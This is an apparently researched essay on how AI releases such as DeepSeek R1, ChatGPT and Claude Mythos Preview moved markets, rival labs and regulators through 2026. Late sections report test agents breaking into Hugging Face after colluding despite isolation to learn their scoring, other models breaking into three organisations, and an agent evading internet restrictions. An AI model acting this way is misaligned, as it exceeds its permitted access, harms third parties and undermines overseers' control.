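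Amodei compares his choice to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He says the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that hold back. Anthropic eventually stopped holding back, and Claude 3, which it released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable AI system then available to the public. Critics told Perrigo that such models add to the competitive pressure Amodei had wanted to avoid.

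### How to measure investors' reactions

Financial economists use event studies to estimate how much of a change in a share's price is unusual. They first predict the share's return (its percentage change in price) from what the whole market did that day. The abnormal return is whatever the prediction leaves over:

abnormal return = r − (α + β × m)

Here r is the share's actual return and m is the market's. Beta (β) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, so a share with a beta of 2 tends to fall by 2% when the market falls by 1%. Alpha (α) is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from a period before the event. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a finance paper on an unrelated subject, uses the trading days from 250 to 30 days beforehand. When an event lasts several days, researchers add up the daily abnormal returns.

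The best-known case involves DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best Western systems at reasoning. On 27 January shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell by 17.0%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 1.5%. If Nvidia's alpha was zero and its beta was 2, its predicted return was −3.0% and its abnormal return was −14.0%. Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion in market value, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), so on these assumptions about $486 billion of the loss was abnormal.

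The true figure is probably larger, because Nvidia made up around 6.5% of the S&P 500 at the time, so its fall accounted for about 1.1 percentage points of the index's 1.5% drop. The other companies together fell by about 0.4%. A prediction based on them would be about −0.8%, which gives an abnormal return of around −16%.

This calculation separates Nvidia's fall from the market's, but it doesn't identify the cause. Any other chip news that day would affect the same number. The method also works badly when investors learn of an event gradually, because the researcher must decide when the event happened.

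### What investors thought they had learned

R1 illustrates that difficulty. American markets were closed for a holiday on the day of the release. Most of the fall came a week later, once analyses had circulated and DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American download chart. DeepSeek's most startling number, the $5.576 million cost of training the model underlying R1, had been public since December 2024, well before it affected prices. Investors may have needed time to check the claims, or they may have reacted to the publicity. American chip shares recovered some of the loss the next day, according to Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium*.

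In a preliminary doctoral paper, *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, Zhao (2025) estimated abnormal returns for American companies from 21 to 28 January. These averaged −4.6% for AI providers and their hardware suppliers. Among other companies, those that had talked more about generative AI in earlier conference calls with investors did 1.2% better than those that had talked less. Investors seem to have concluded that cheap, open models would hurt companies that sell AI and help those that use it.

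Zhao values the users' gain at about $200 billion across 733 companies. That figure assumes that the companies in the comparison group neither gained nor lost from R1, which Zhao cannot establish. The six-day trading window also begins on the day OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres, which was good news for hardware suppliers. Zhao's checks account for the new administration's tariffs, but they cannot rule out the effects of all other news in that period.

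The main event study of ChatGPT also concerns users of AI, not competitors. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) measured companies' exposure to generative AI by whether it could do their employees' tasks. Buying shares in the more exposed companies and selling shares in the less exposed ones earned 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and the effect was stronger for companies with more data.

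A Chinese release in July 2026 provides a useful comparison with R1. Kimi K3, from the laboratory Moonshot AI, was also close to the frontier, but Moonshot charged far more for it. R1 had cost $2.19 per million output tokens, when OpenAI charged $60 for its rival o1-preview. Kimi K3 cost $15, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared the price changes around the two releases:

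| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax (Chinese laboratory) | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese laboratory) | no data | −35.1% |

These are raw changes, not adjusted for the returns a market model would predict. The indices fell by almost the same amount, but different companies were hurt. Taboga argues that R1 showed how cheaply anyone could build and run AI, which threatened chip makers. Kimi K3 showed that one more company could supply frontier AI at roughly the usual price, which threatened other laboratories with little else to sell. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop AI but have other large businesses, hardly fell.

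If Taboga is right, investors care less about a demonstrated capability than about its cost and who else can now sell it. But his evidence is only suggestive, because he does not try to separate the effect of either model from other events. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and the July period also included a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

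Two famous episodes may also be unrepresentative. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied many releases between January 2024 and April 2026. They ranked companies by how closely their share prices followed growth in AI use, which they measured on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. Over the five days around a release by a frontier developer, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7%. After adjustment for standard risk factors, the gap was 0.9%, which is significant only at the 10% level. The most exposed companies also led by 0.60% a week over the whole period and by 0.34% a week with release weeks left out, so more than half of their weekly advantage had no direct link to any release.

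### Rivals and Washington after R1

R1 gave competitors a working model, a description of its method, and proof that the approach worked. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites reports that Meta set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out DeepSeek's techniques. This is good evidence that Meta was responding to R1, because it would have had no reason to study the model before it existed.

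On 20 December, before R1 came out, OpenAI announced its o3-mini reasoning model and said it planned to release it around the end of January. It released the model on 31 January. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) describes two price cuts within days and says that OpenAI deployed o3-mini "in response", but the launch was on schedule. R1 may have affected the price or the terms. Altman wrote on 27 January that the company would bring some releases forward, but he didn't say which.

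In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Taboga treats this release, along with Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron models, as a response to Chinese competition. The explanation fits OpenAI, which reversed a policy of several years, better than it fits Google, which had been releasing Gemma models since February 2024.

On the day of the sell-off, President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry, but also said that cheaper methods could be a good thing. His administration had already revoked President Biden's order on AI safety reporting on 20 January and, three days later, ordered officials to remove barriers to AI development, before most politicians had heard of R1. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race", continued the same policy. DeepSeek's release gave supporters of the policy a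 vivid argument, but they had already won the debate inside the administration.

Restrictions on DeepSeek itself are easier to attribute to the release. Australia banned its products from federal government systems on 4 February 2025, and the Czech government imposed a similar ban in July. In June, members of both American parties proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from countries such as China. Taboga notes that Congress had not passed it by August 2026.

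### Capital spending from 2024 to 2026

If frontier AI really needed fewer chips than people had thought, the largest buyers should have reduced their plans. They did the opposite. The table gives capital spending in billions of dollars, from the companies' own announcements:

| | Spent in 2024 | Plan for 2025, early that year | Spent in 2025 | Plan for 2026, early that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
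| Alphabet | 53 | 75 | 91 | 175–185 |
| Amazon | 83 | about 100 | 131 | about 200 |
| Meta | 39 | 60–65 | 72 | 115–135 |

Together the three companies spent about two-thirds more in 2025 than in 2024, and their first plans for 2026 implied a similar rise. AI data centres account for most of the growth, though some of the money went to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

The timing of spending plans in early 2025 provides a rough test of R1's effect. On 3 January, before R1's release, Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the financial year ending that June. Meta published its plan on 24 January, after the release but before the sell-off. Alphabet and Amazon announced theirs in the first week of February, after the sell-off. All four companies planned large increases. R1 evidently did not lead them to cut back, but it is just as hard to argue that it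 caused the increases.

The spending cannot be attributed to any other single demonstration either. A data centre takes years to plan and build, so each year's spending reflects decisions made over several earlier years. Frontier developers released major models every few months throughout the period, so no gap between releases is long enough to serve as a baseline. The companies were also responding to demand from paying customers and to one another's budgets. A demonstration may affect all of these, but company accounts do not show how much each contributed to spending.

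Cheaper AI can lead to more spending. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a Victorian who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal. OpenRouter's users processed 0.53 trillion tokens a week when R1 appeared and 7.49 trillion a year later, about 14 times as many. If the cost of each token had fallen by 90% in that time, total spending would still have risen by about 40%. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in spring 2025 to $82 billion in spring 2026. The investors who sold its shares may still have been right that R1 reduced demand for chips, because revenue might have grown more without R1.

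In the same data, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 64% of OpenRouter's traffic when R1 appeared and 62% a year later, which casts doubt on the idea that R1 took customers away from American laboratories. Only after that did their share fall sharply, reaching 23% by July 2026. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who can switch models easily.

### Launches and restrictions in 2026

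Meta and OpenAI launched models soon after Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and rivals responded just as quickly to Kimi K3 in July. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days, overtaking Kimi K3 on a widely used index of AI performance, and Google also introduced new models. These models, too, must have been well under way before Kimi K3 came out.

Some commentators think that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve and release them when a competitor advances. Taboga considers the sequence consistent with this but knows of no public evidence for it. If the commentators are right, a rival's demonstration changes when a laboratory releases a model but has little effect on when it develops the capability. Outsiders who measure catch-up times from release dates would then mistake a decision to release a model for rapid technical progress.

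In early September, within days of OpenAI announcing GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and cut prices for typical uses by around 25%, according to Rediff. Anthropic could have cut prices in response to OpenAI more easily than it could have prepared new models at short notice, but a planned saving in running costs would explain the cut equally well. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22.

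OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's release by several weeks to build stronger protections. It limited the most advanced hacking features to vetted users at first, with wider defensive access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic had handled Mythos Preview in a similar way five months earlier, which may have made a restricted launch easier for OpenAI to defend to customers and investors. But OpenAI's own rules require stronger safeguards for a model rated "Critical", so it might have done the same anyway.

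Safety researchers also worried about reports suggesting that Astra used "recurrent depth", a technique that moves some of a model's reasoning out of readable text and into internal calculations. This lowers cost and improves performance, but it makes the model harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, called it "the single worst development for AI security and safety to date". If the reports are accurate, OpenAI traded safety for performance, much as developers do in the race models. Nothing published links that choice to any particular demonstration by a competitor, and OpenAI must have chosen the design well before Astra's launch.

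### Calls to slow down

On 12 September Amodei published an essay that called on frontier developers to improve their models more slowly. He expected progress would still seem fast, and he urged developers to use the extra time well. He also committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. According to Rediff, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

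Meta did not join them. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested a few days later that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, which implies that companies can decide for themselves when to slow down.

Recent demonstrations probably made these calls more urgent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes a debate within OpenAI that followed Astra's release and the July attack on Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on 6 September that no laboratory had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Amodei's concern was much older. He had given the danger of a race as a reason for withholding Claude in 2022. The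 summer's events may have mattered mainly because they persuaded his competitors, or made it harder for them to disagree in public.

So far there is more evidence that AI firms have changed what they say than what they do. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts followed in October and the Riemann proof in November, though neither company had promised to stop making demonstrations. A developer could train its next model more slowly while publicising what its current one can do, and outsiders would have trouble detecting the slowdown.

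OpenAI paused some of its work twice, both times after failures in its own systems. It paused parts of its frontier development after the attack on Hugging Face, which happened two months before Amodei's essay. In late September it paused the training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and it reportedly shelved the planned October public release of a successor to Astra. The essay may have made the second pause easier to announce, but the agent incident is enough to explain it.

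Several people doubted that the companies would slow down for long. Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, told Rediff that competition made it impossible to stop models improving, and that China might go ahead if the United States stopped. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie said that people who thought they could control the speed of development were deluding themselves. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills that would have required outside audits. Companies may prefer voluntary evaluations to legally required ones because they can later change their minds.

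### Racing for revenue

These demonstrations may not have mattered much, because AI companies would have competed for customers without them. Much of the evidence fits this view. Google had LaMDA before ChatGPT, and before R1, OpenAI had already scheduled o3-mini and Microsoft had already announced its spending. Arbel and Tokson want governments to stop treating AI as a race with China, but they expect normal competition to keep development going even if governments do.

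Even a company that cares only about revenue has to guess what customers will buy and what its engineers can build, and demonstrations improve both guesses. ChatGPT showed Google that chatbots were popular. Arbel and Tokson argue that OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, showed engineers what was feasible. Researchers had long suspected that a model would improve if it used more computing power on each answer, and o1 showed that this worked at scale, although OpenAI revealed little about how. Competitors then moved effort towards what Arbel and Tokson call "a confirmed target", and DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1. Their evidence is mainly the order of events, but their explanation assumes no motive beyond profit.

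OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes is harder to explain as an attempt to increase sales. The company spent millions of dollars on a proof that no customer had ordered, after hearing that a competitor might have one. The theory that companies seek revenue can be stretched to include this work, because prestige helps a company raise money and recruit staff, but if the theory covers every motive, it can't predict how a company will react to a demonstration.

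In the best-documented cases, a demonstration led companies already in the field to move a launch by months or a research project by weeks. Demonstrations may have most affected companies that did not yet exist. Musk founded xAI in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how large the market could be, and DeepSeek was founded the same year. But both companies had a head start. Musk had helped set up OpenAI in 2015, and the hedge fund behind DeepSeek had bought thousands of advanced Nvidia chips before ChatGPT came out.

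## How regulators and governments responded

An executive can quickly redirect a company's engineers, but a government usually has to take several steps before it can compel anyone to act. Officials first have to notice a capability demonstration, then ask the developer and the industries that might suffer what it means. Supervisors may then use the legal powers they already have over banks, personal data or exports. A new law comes last because it needs the most people to agree. Other factors influence every step, so it is easier to trace a demonstration's effect on an emergency meeting than on a statute.

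### Focusing events and fading attention

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event that moves an issue up the policy agenda. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Thomas Birkland adds that such events are rare, that they do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time. Birkland studied natural disasters and oil spills, and found that an event matters more when an organised group has proposals ready. Earthquake scientists and engineers had proposals ready, while their counterparts working on hurricanes largely did not.

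John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that advocates keep their favourite solutions on hand and wait for a problem that will make politicians listen. If Kingdon is right, a policy adopted soon after a demonstration will often look like a response to it even though advocates drafted most of it earlier. The demonstration may still have decided whether the policy passed.

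Public attention often fades before a law passes. Anthony Downs described the usual course in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). The public discovers a problem with alarm and is confident of solving it, then learns what a solution would cost and who would have to pay, and gradually loses interest as newer issues appear. The businesses that would bear the cost keep following the issue because their stakes haven't changed. Interest in a capability demonstration is especially likely to fade in this way because the demonstration usually harms nobody, so there are no victims to keep the subject alive and officials have to imagine the damage.

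### ChatGPT and the European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal classified AI systems by their intended use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or marking exams. Chatbots would have to tell users that they were talking to a machine. Most other systems would face no new duties.

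The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act had no obvious place for a model that can write a poem, a contract or a rejection letter, because such a model has no single intended use. National governments noticed this gap well before the public did. Slovenia, which was chairing their negotiations, added a passage on general-purpose AI in November 2021, mainly to say that such systems would not fall under the Act merely for being general. France proposed real duties in the spring of 2022. The governments adopted their joint position, with a chapter on general-purpose AI, on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, which was too little time to have negotiated the chapter in response.

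After ChatGPT's release, lawmakers changed how much the Act would demand and of whom. The governments' version had left the details of the duties to a later decision by the Commission. In February 2023 the two members of the European Parliament leading its work on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. In April they and ten colleagues published an open letter promising rules specifically for the large models on which other products are built. They wrote that AI was advancing faster, and less predictably, than policymakers had expected. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, had already cited ChatGPT as a reason for passing the Act. These statements are direct evidence of ChatGPT's influence because they came from people who were writing the law at the time. But those people also wanted the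 bill to pass, which gave them a reason to link it to such a famous product.

Parliament adopted its tougher version in June 2023. By November people had begun to weigh the drawbacks, as in the cycle that Downs described. France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the models themselves, partly to protect young European developers such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The negotiators reached a compromise on the night of 8 December. Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

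That threshold is based on computing, which a developer has to report whether or not it demonstrates the model. The Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities. A developer therefore can't avoid these rules by giving fewer demonstrations.

EU lawmakers were already considering rules on general-purpose models before ChatGPT launched, but it seems to have strengthened those rules and made them harder to remove. Without ChatGPT, the EU's AI Act would probably have contained some version of the governments' weaker chapter. The duties on model developers began to apply on 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's launch.

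### Italy's temporary order

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about people. The service returned on 28 April after OpenAI added a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data and a question about age. By then, European data protection authorities had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT.

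The authority could move quickly because it could act alone and needed no new law. It enforced the General Data Protection Regulation, which had applied since 2018. It was also helped by a fault on 20 March that had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details.

Acting quickly limited the order to matters covered by data protection law, so it did not address whether a machine that writes fluent text is dangerous. Many of the authority's objections would have applied equally to OpenAI's earlier models, which were trained on much the same kind of data but which few Italians had heard of. The regulator acted more because ChatGPT was popular than because of what it could do.

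### What Anthropic showed and withheld in April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a developer presenting a dangerous capability as a defensive one. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

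Anthropic described these three flaws in some detail because the software's maintainers had already fixed them. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash reveals nothing about the document's contents but lets anyone check later that nobody has altered it. Once a fix was released, outsiders could confirm that Anthropic had known of the flaw in April, but until then they could not judge how serious it was. Anthropic's security team estimated that over 99% of the flaws still had no patch.

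The company restricted the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

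Rivals therefore learned that the capability was feasible and that Anthropic had it. Partners could use it, but nobody outside the company received the weights or the training method. Anthropic predicted that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and gave this as its reason for acting at once. On 6 October it replaced the arrangement with a wider programme in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

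### Banks and their supervisors

On the day of the announcement, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of large American banks to the Treasury. Officials wanted the banks to know about and prepare for the risk from Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) names the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase, the bank already using the model, could not attend. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

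Mythos was the subject of the meeting and clearly the reason for it, but the public demonstration probably did not prompt it. Two officials of that rank are unlikely to have read an announcement, assessed it and gathered five bank chiefs within hours. Anthropic had already been discussing the model with the government, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concluded that the meeting was "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions". Many of the bankers were already in Washington for an industry gathering, which made a meeting at short notice possible. Officials might well have held it even without a public announcement.

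The responses of supervisors abroad are better evidence of the announcement's effect, since fewer of them had been briefed. The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks about Mythos on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned a meeting with bank and insurance executives, Bloomberg reported. Supervisors at the European Central Bank reportedly prepared questions for the banks they oversee. Britain could also check Anthropic's claims. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published an evaluation of Mythos Preview within a week.

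In Australia, the prudential regulator, APRA, wrote to banks, insurers and pension funds at the end of April, warning that their security was not keeping up with AI and mentioning Mythos. But APRA had been questioning large firms about their use of AI since late 2025, so it would probably have sent a similar warning anyway. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators of the largest economies coordinate through the Financial Stability Board, chaired by Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey. Anthropic reportedly agreed in May to brief the board's members on the weaknesses Mythos had found.

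The European Union was as worried about getting access to Mythos as about being attacked with it. Most of the launch partners were American, so European officials had to protect their systems against a tool they could not examine. PPC Land (2026) reports that on 1 June, almost eight weeks after the announcement, the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos.

Almost all of this supervision consisted of conversations. Bank supervisors can order a bank to hold more capital or repair its systems, and in recent years they have made banks hold some capital against cyberattacks. But none of the April meetings appears to have produced a new binding requirement.

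### An American order and an export ban

The Trump administration had been hostile to AI regulation. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) recalls that on 20 March, less than three weeks before the Mythos announcement, the White House had published a plan for legislation that would leave AI companies largely free. On 6 May Hassett said that the government was studying an order under which new models would go through a process until they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). (The FDA is the agency that approves medicines in the United States.)

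Mythos may only partly explain this apparent reversal. Before it came out, officials were already working on a framework for the Pentagon to test models used by government, according to an anonymous source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). This is what Kingdon would predict. Mythos seems to have turned a modest plan for testing the government's own purchases into a debate about approving every frontier model.

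The administration invited technology executives to a signing ceremony for the executive order on 21 May, then cancelled it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the order by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly called the draft something "doomers wanted". *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent complained inside the government that the response was too slow, and that agencies argued over who should lead it. By late May, six weeks had passed since the announcement without a catastrophic attack, and people with something to lose from the order were still lobbying.

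The president signed a softer version on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency decides which models have hacking abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the May draft, before they offer such a model to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licence or permit for new models. The order's binding parts apply to government agencies, which had to strengthen their defences and set up a clearinghouse to sort, confirm and help repair software flaws.

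The order never mentions Mythos or Anthropic, but its contents connect it to them. It covers hacking but not biological weapons or any other danger, and a clearinghouse for flaws is what a government would want after hearing that an AI model had found thousands of them. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* traces the order to Mythos but concludes that the model changed the administration's general approach very little. The main developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies.

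Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department took a far more forceful step, using an existing power to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its newer models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. It complained that the government had given no specific details of its concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

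A private warning apparently prompted the controls. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, understood that another company had told the government about a way around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic with Bessent. Officials acted before the testing process in their own executive order could have started. Two weeks later they let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders of important systems, as Fortune (2026) reported, and on 30 June they lifted the controls. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

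| | After ChatGPT (30 November 2022) | After Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Binding order against a product | Italy, after 120 days | United States, after 66 days, against later models |
| Law that the order relied on | Data protection | Export control |
| How long the service was off | About four weeks | Under three weeks |
| New legal duties for developers | European Union, after 32 months | None in American federal law by late October 2026 |

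In both cases, officials used an old law against a specific fault, and the order ended once the company had satisfied them. The April demonstration may have made the US government quicker to believe that a loophole in Anthropic's safeguards was an emergency, but it was not the immediate cause of the US order. An official who didn't know about the demonstration could have made the same decision based on Amazon's warning.

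### Whether the defensive framing helped

Officials seem to have accepted the presentation of Mythos Preview as a defensive tool. Hassett listed Anthropic's agreement to hold back the model among the steps keeping people safe. The government was then fighting Anthropic in court because the Pentagon had declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Even so, Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Amodei ten days after the announcement, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) treated as a sign that relations were improving. Officials also looked for ways around the ban on federal agencies using Anthropic's products so that they could use Mythos for the government's own defence.

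The same presentation also caused alarm. To explain why defenders needed a head start, Anthropic had to say publicly how good the model was at attack, and it warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Bloomberg observed that regulators' caution echoed the company's own. Anthropic could truthfully have announced the model as a better programming assistant that also found bugs, which would probably have brought fewer bankers to the Treasury. Because Anthropic limited access, governments without it also learned that they were exposed.

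In April, Anthropic described the model as a tool for defenders and also withheld it from everyone else. Officials praised the restriction, so whatever calm there was should not be credited to the word "defensive". When Anthropic offered Fable 5 widely in June, with safeguards but no exclusive list of partners, an export ban followed within days despite the company's reputation for caution. The comparison is imperfect, because officials had heard of a specific loophole in June and had not in April. Still, it fits the pattern in the Japanese and North Korean rocket programmes, where verifiable restraint mattered much more than the label.

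### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test would score them.

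A planned demonstration shows what a system can do when its developer wants it to. No one at OpenAI chose this demonstration, so the intrusion also showed outsiders what a system might do unasked and how long its developer would take to notice. The intrusion had a real victim, and it met Birkland's definition more closely than the Mythos announcement had, because officials learned of it at about the same time as everyone else. It was also hard to dismiss as publicity because it embarrassed the company.

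Anthropic then checked its own records and disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The July intrusion therefore also revealed information about a competitor, which a planned demonstration rarely does.

After Mythos Preview, officials had asked Anthropic for help and warned possible victims, but after July they investigated the developers. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that pressure from federal agencies grew after a series of break-ins by AI agents, especially the one at Hugging Face, and cites the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several AI companies as its example. The commission, which protects consumers and competition, was expected to demand documents and testimony from executives.

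Axios reported that the commission had begun its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The incident therefore cannot have started the inquiry, though it may have widened it or made it more urgent.

State laws are also hard to attribute to the summer's events. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that break-ins by agents helped prompt a wave of state rules on safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. But California had already passed a law in September 2025 requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The summer's events are more likely to have influenced new state laws on outside auditors, including those that California's governor signed in October 2026, though legislators usually need more than three months to write and pass a bill.

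### The White House accord

On 29 September the president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, each company agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. Nobody can enforce the accord, though the president called it "morally binding". On legislation, the text suggests only that it may make sense "over time". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

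The accord followed the July intrusion, Amodei's call for a slower pace and OpenAI's second pause, and any of them could have contributed. Its wording is again a better clue than its date. The June order dealt with people who use AI to attack computers, whereas the accord commits companies to prevent their models from hacking or gaining access to systems in ways nobody intended. That clause describes what happened at Hugging Face, and nothing in the Mythos announcement would have suggested it. Demonstrations had less influence on the accord's voluntary form, since President Biden had obtained voluntary commitments from much the same companies in 2023 and this administration had preferred voluntary measures all year.

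Implementation has begun slowly. On 4 October the president created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials and gave it 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, so the report is due at the start of February 2027. On 3 December members of the group met the signatories and set deadlines. The companies are to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January.

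Officials also used the December meeting to calm people, repeating the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies were not "an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI during trade talks before their leaders met in September. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by China Daily, called the exchanges candid and constructive. Days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

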